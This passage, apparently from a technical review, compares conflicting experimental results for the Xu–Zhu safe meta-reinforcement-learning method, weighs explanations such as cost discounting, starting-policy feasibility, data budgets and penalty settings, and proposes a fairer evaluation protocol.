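| Ni and Kamgarpour | 7×7 grid | Known to be feasible on every task | Same distribution as in training | Safe throughout |
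| Moeini and colleagues | One grid, four simulated robots | Meta-policy from training | Held-out speeds, shifted layouts | Violations did not fall on the speed tasks |
| Li and colleagues | HalfCheetah | Not reported | Not reported | Left out of the comparison |

The results conflict less directly than they appear to in the table. Anytime safety does not require costs to fall, and the Xu–Zhu update lets a policy's cost rise while there is budget left, so finding that the method "did not reduce violations" does not show that it broke the limit. But Moeini and colleagues found that the method behaved the same whatever the budget, and on the speed tasks they drew budgets between 0 and 5. An agent with a constant cost of 2 would go over budget in 40% of those draws, so the method probably did break some limits.

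Part of the excess could come from how the cost was counted. The Xu–Zhu formula limits the discounted cost, while Moeini and colleagues report the undiscounted total. They list a discount factor of 0.99 for this baseline and episodes of up to 75 steps. If violations are spread evenly over a 75-step episode, a discounted cost of 5 corresponds to an undiscounted cost of about 7.1, so a policy that exactly met a discounted limit of 5 would be reported as 42% over it.

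The guarantee requires a first policy that is feasible on the new task. Ni and Kamgarpour gave every method such a policy. Moeini and colleagues instead trained a meta-policy with Xu and Zhu's original code, and do not report whether it was feasible on each test task under that task's budget. A single policy that is safe on all the speed tasks should exist, since a robot can move slowly, but training may not have found one. If it did not, the guarantee does not cover the policies that followed.

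**Data budgets.** Too little meta-training seems unlikely to have caused the poor result. Moeini and colleagues ran 15,000 meta-training iterations of 20 tasks each, at least 30 times as many as Xu and Zhu plot, although iterations in the two studies may differ in size. Data on the new task could matter more, because the agent needs it to estimate how each action affects its costs. Moeini and colleagues list batches of 1,500 steps for the robot environments, but don't say whether each update at test time used a full batch or a single episode of at most 75 steps. Cost estimates from a single episode would be much noisier.

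The amount of data may also explain why Li and colleagues could not get satisfactory performance from this method or from those of Khattar and colleagues and of Cho and Sun. They suggest that the methods may use data inefficiently, but do not report their interaction budget or results for each method. They also do not say whether the problem was low reward or high cost, so their remark is not evidence that the Xu–Zhu method is unsafe.

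Moeini and colleagues moved the goals and obstacles towards the edge of the map for their navigation tests. Ni and Kamgarpour's grid-world test had no such shift, and the starting policy was already safe at the highest possible noise level. A shift could explain poor results in navigation, but it is a weaker explanation for the speed tasks, where the test speeds lay within the training range and violations still did not fall.

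The algorithm's settings may also have differed. Moeini and colleagues list a single penalty weight, 1.0, for both of their gradient-based baselines. If this is the $\lambda$ in the Xu–Zhu formula, the theorem would require a value of $198\,\alpha A^{\max}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the guarantee would not apply unless $\alpha A^{\max}$ was about 0.005 or less. Practical versions of an algorithm often use smaller penalties than its proof requires, so a smaller penalty would not by itself explain why one group saw violations and another did not.

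No published experiment changes one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The results could mean that the method works only from a feasible start with good cost estimates, or that it does poorly on particular kinds of task.

### What a fair test would report

A fair test would report the cost of every policy on every test task, starting with the meta-policy before any adaptation, alongside that task's budget. It would use the same definition of cost in the constraint and in the results. It would also report how many steps each agent took on the new task, including those used to estimate costs, and would report results for tasks inside the training range separately from results for shifted tasks.

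In simulation, researchers can freeze each policy and run it for extra episodes that the agent never learns from. This accurately estimates the policy's expected cost without helping the agent adapt. With 128 episodes per policy, the number Tomilin and colleagues use, the standard error is about 0.25 if episode costs follow a Poisson distribution with mean 8. Testing 16 successive policies on 300 tasks, with 75 steps per episode, would take about 46 million steps, less than a tenth of the 500 million in one of Tomilin and colleagues' training runs. If no policy exceeded its budget on any of the 300 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe tasks would be 1%.

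For the Xu–Zhu method, the most informative version of this test would run the speed tasks from both the trained meta-policy and a slow policy that is feasible on every task, using one episode per update and then twenty. If violations occurred only when starting from the trained meta-policy, that would suggest meta-training was the cause. Violations from the slow policy that disappeared with twenty episodes per update would suggest a problem with the cost estimates.
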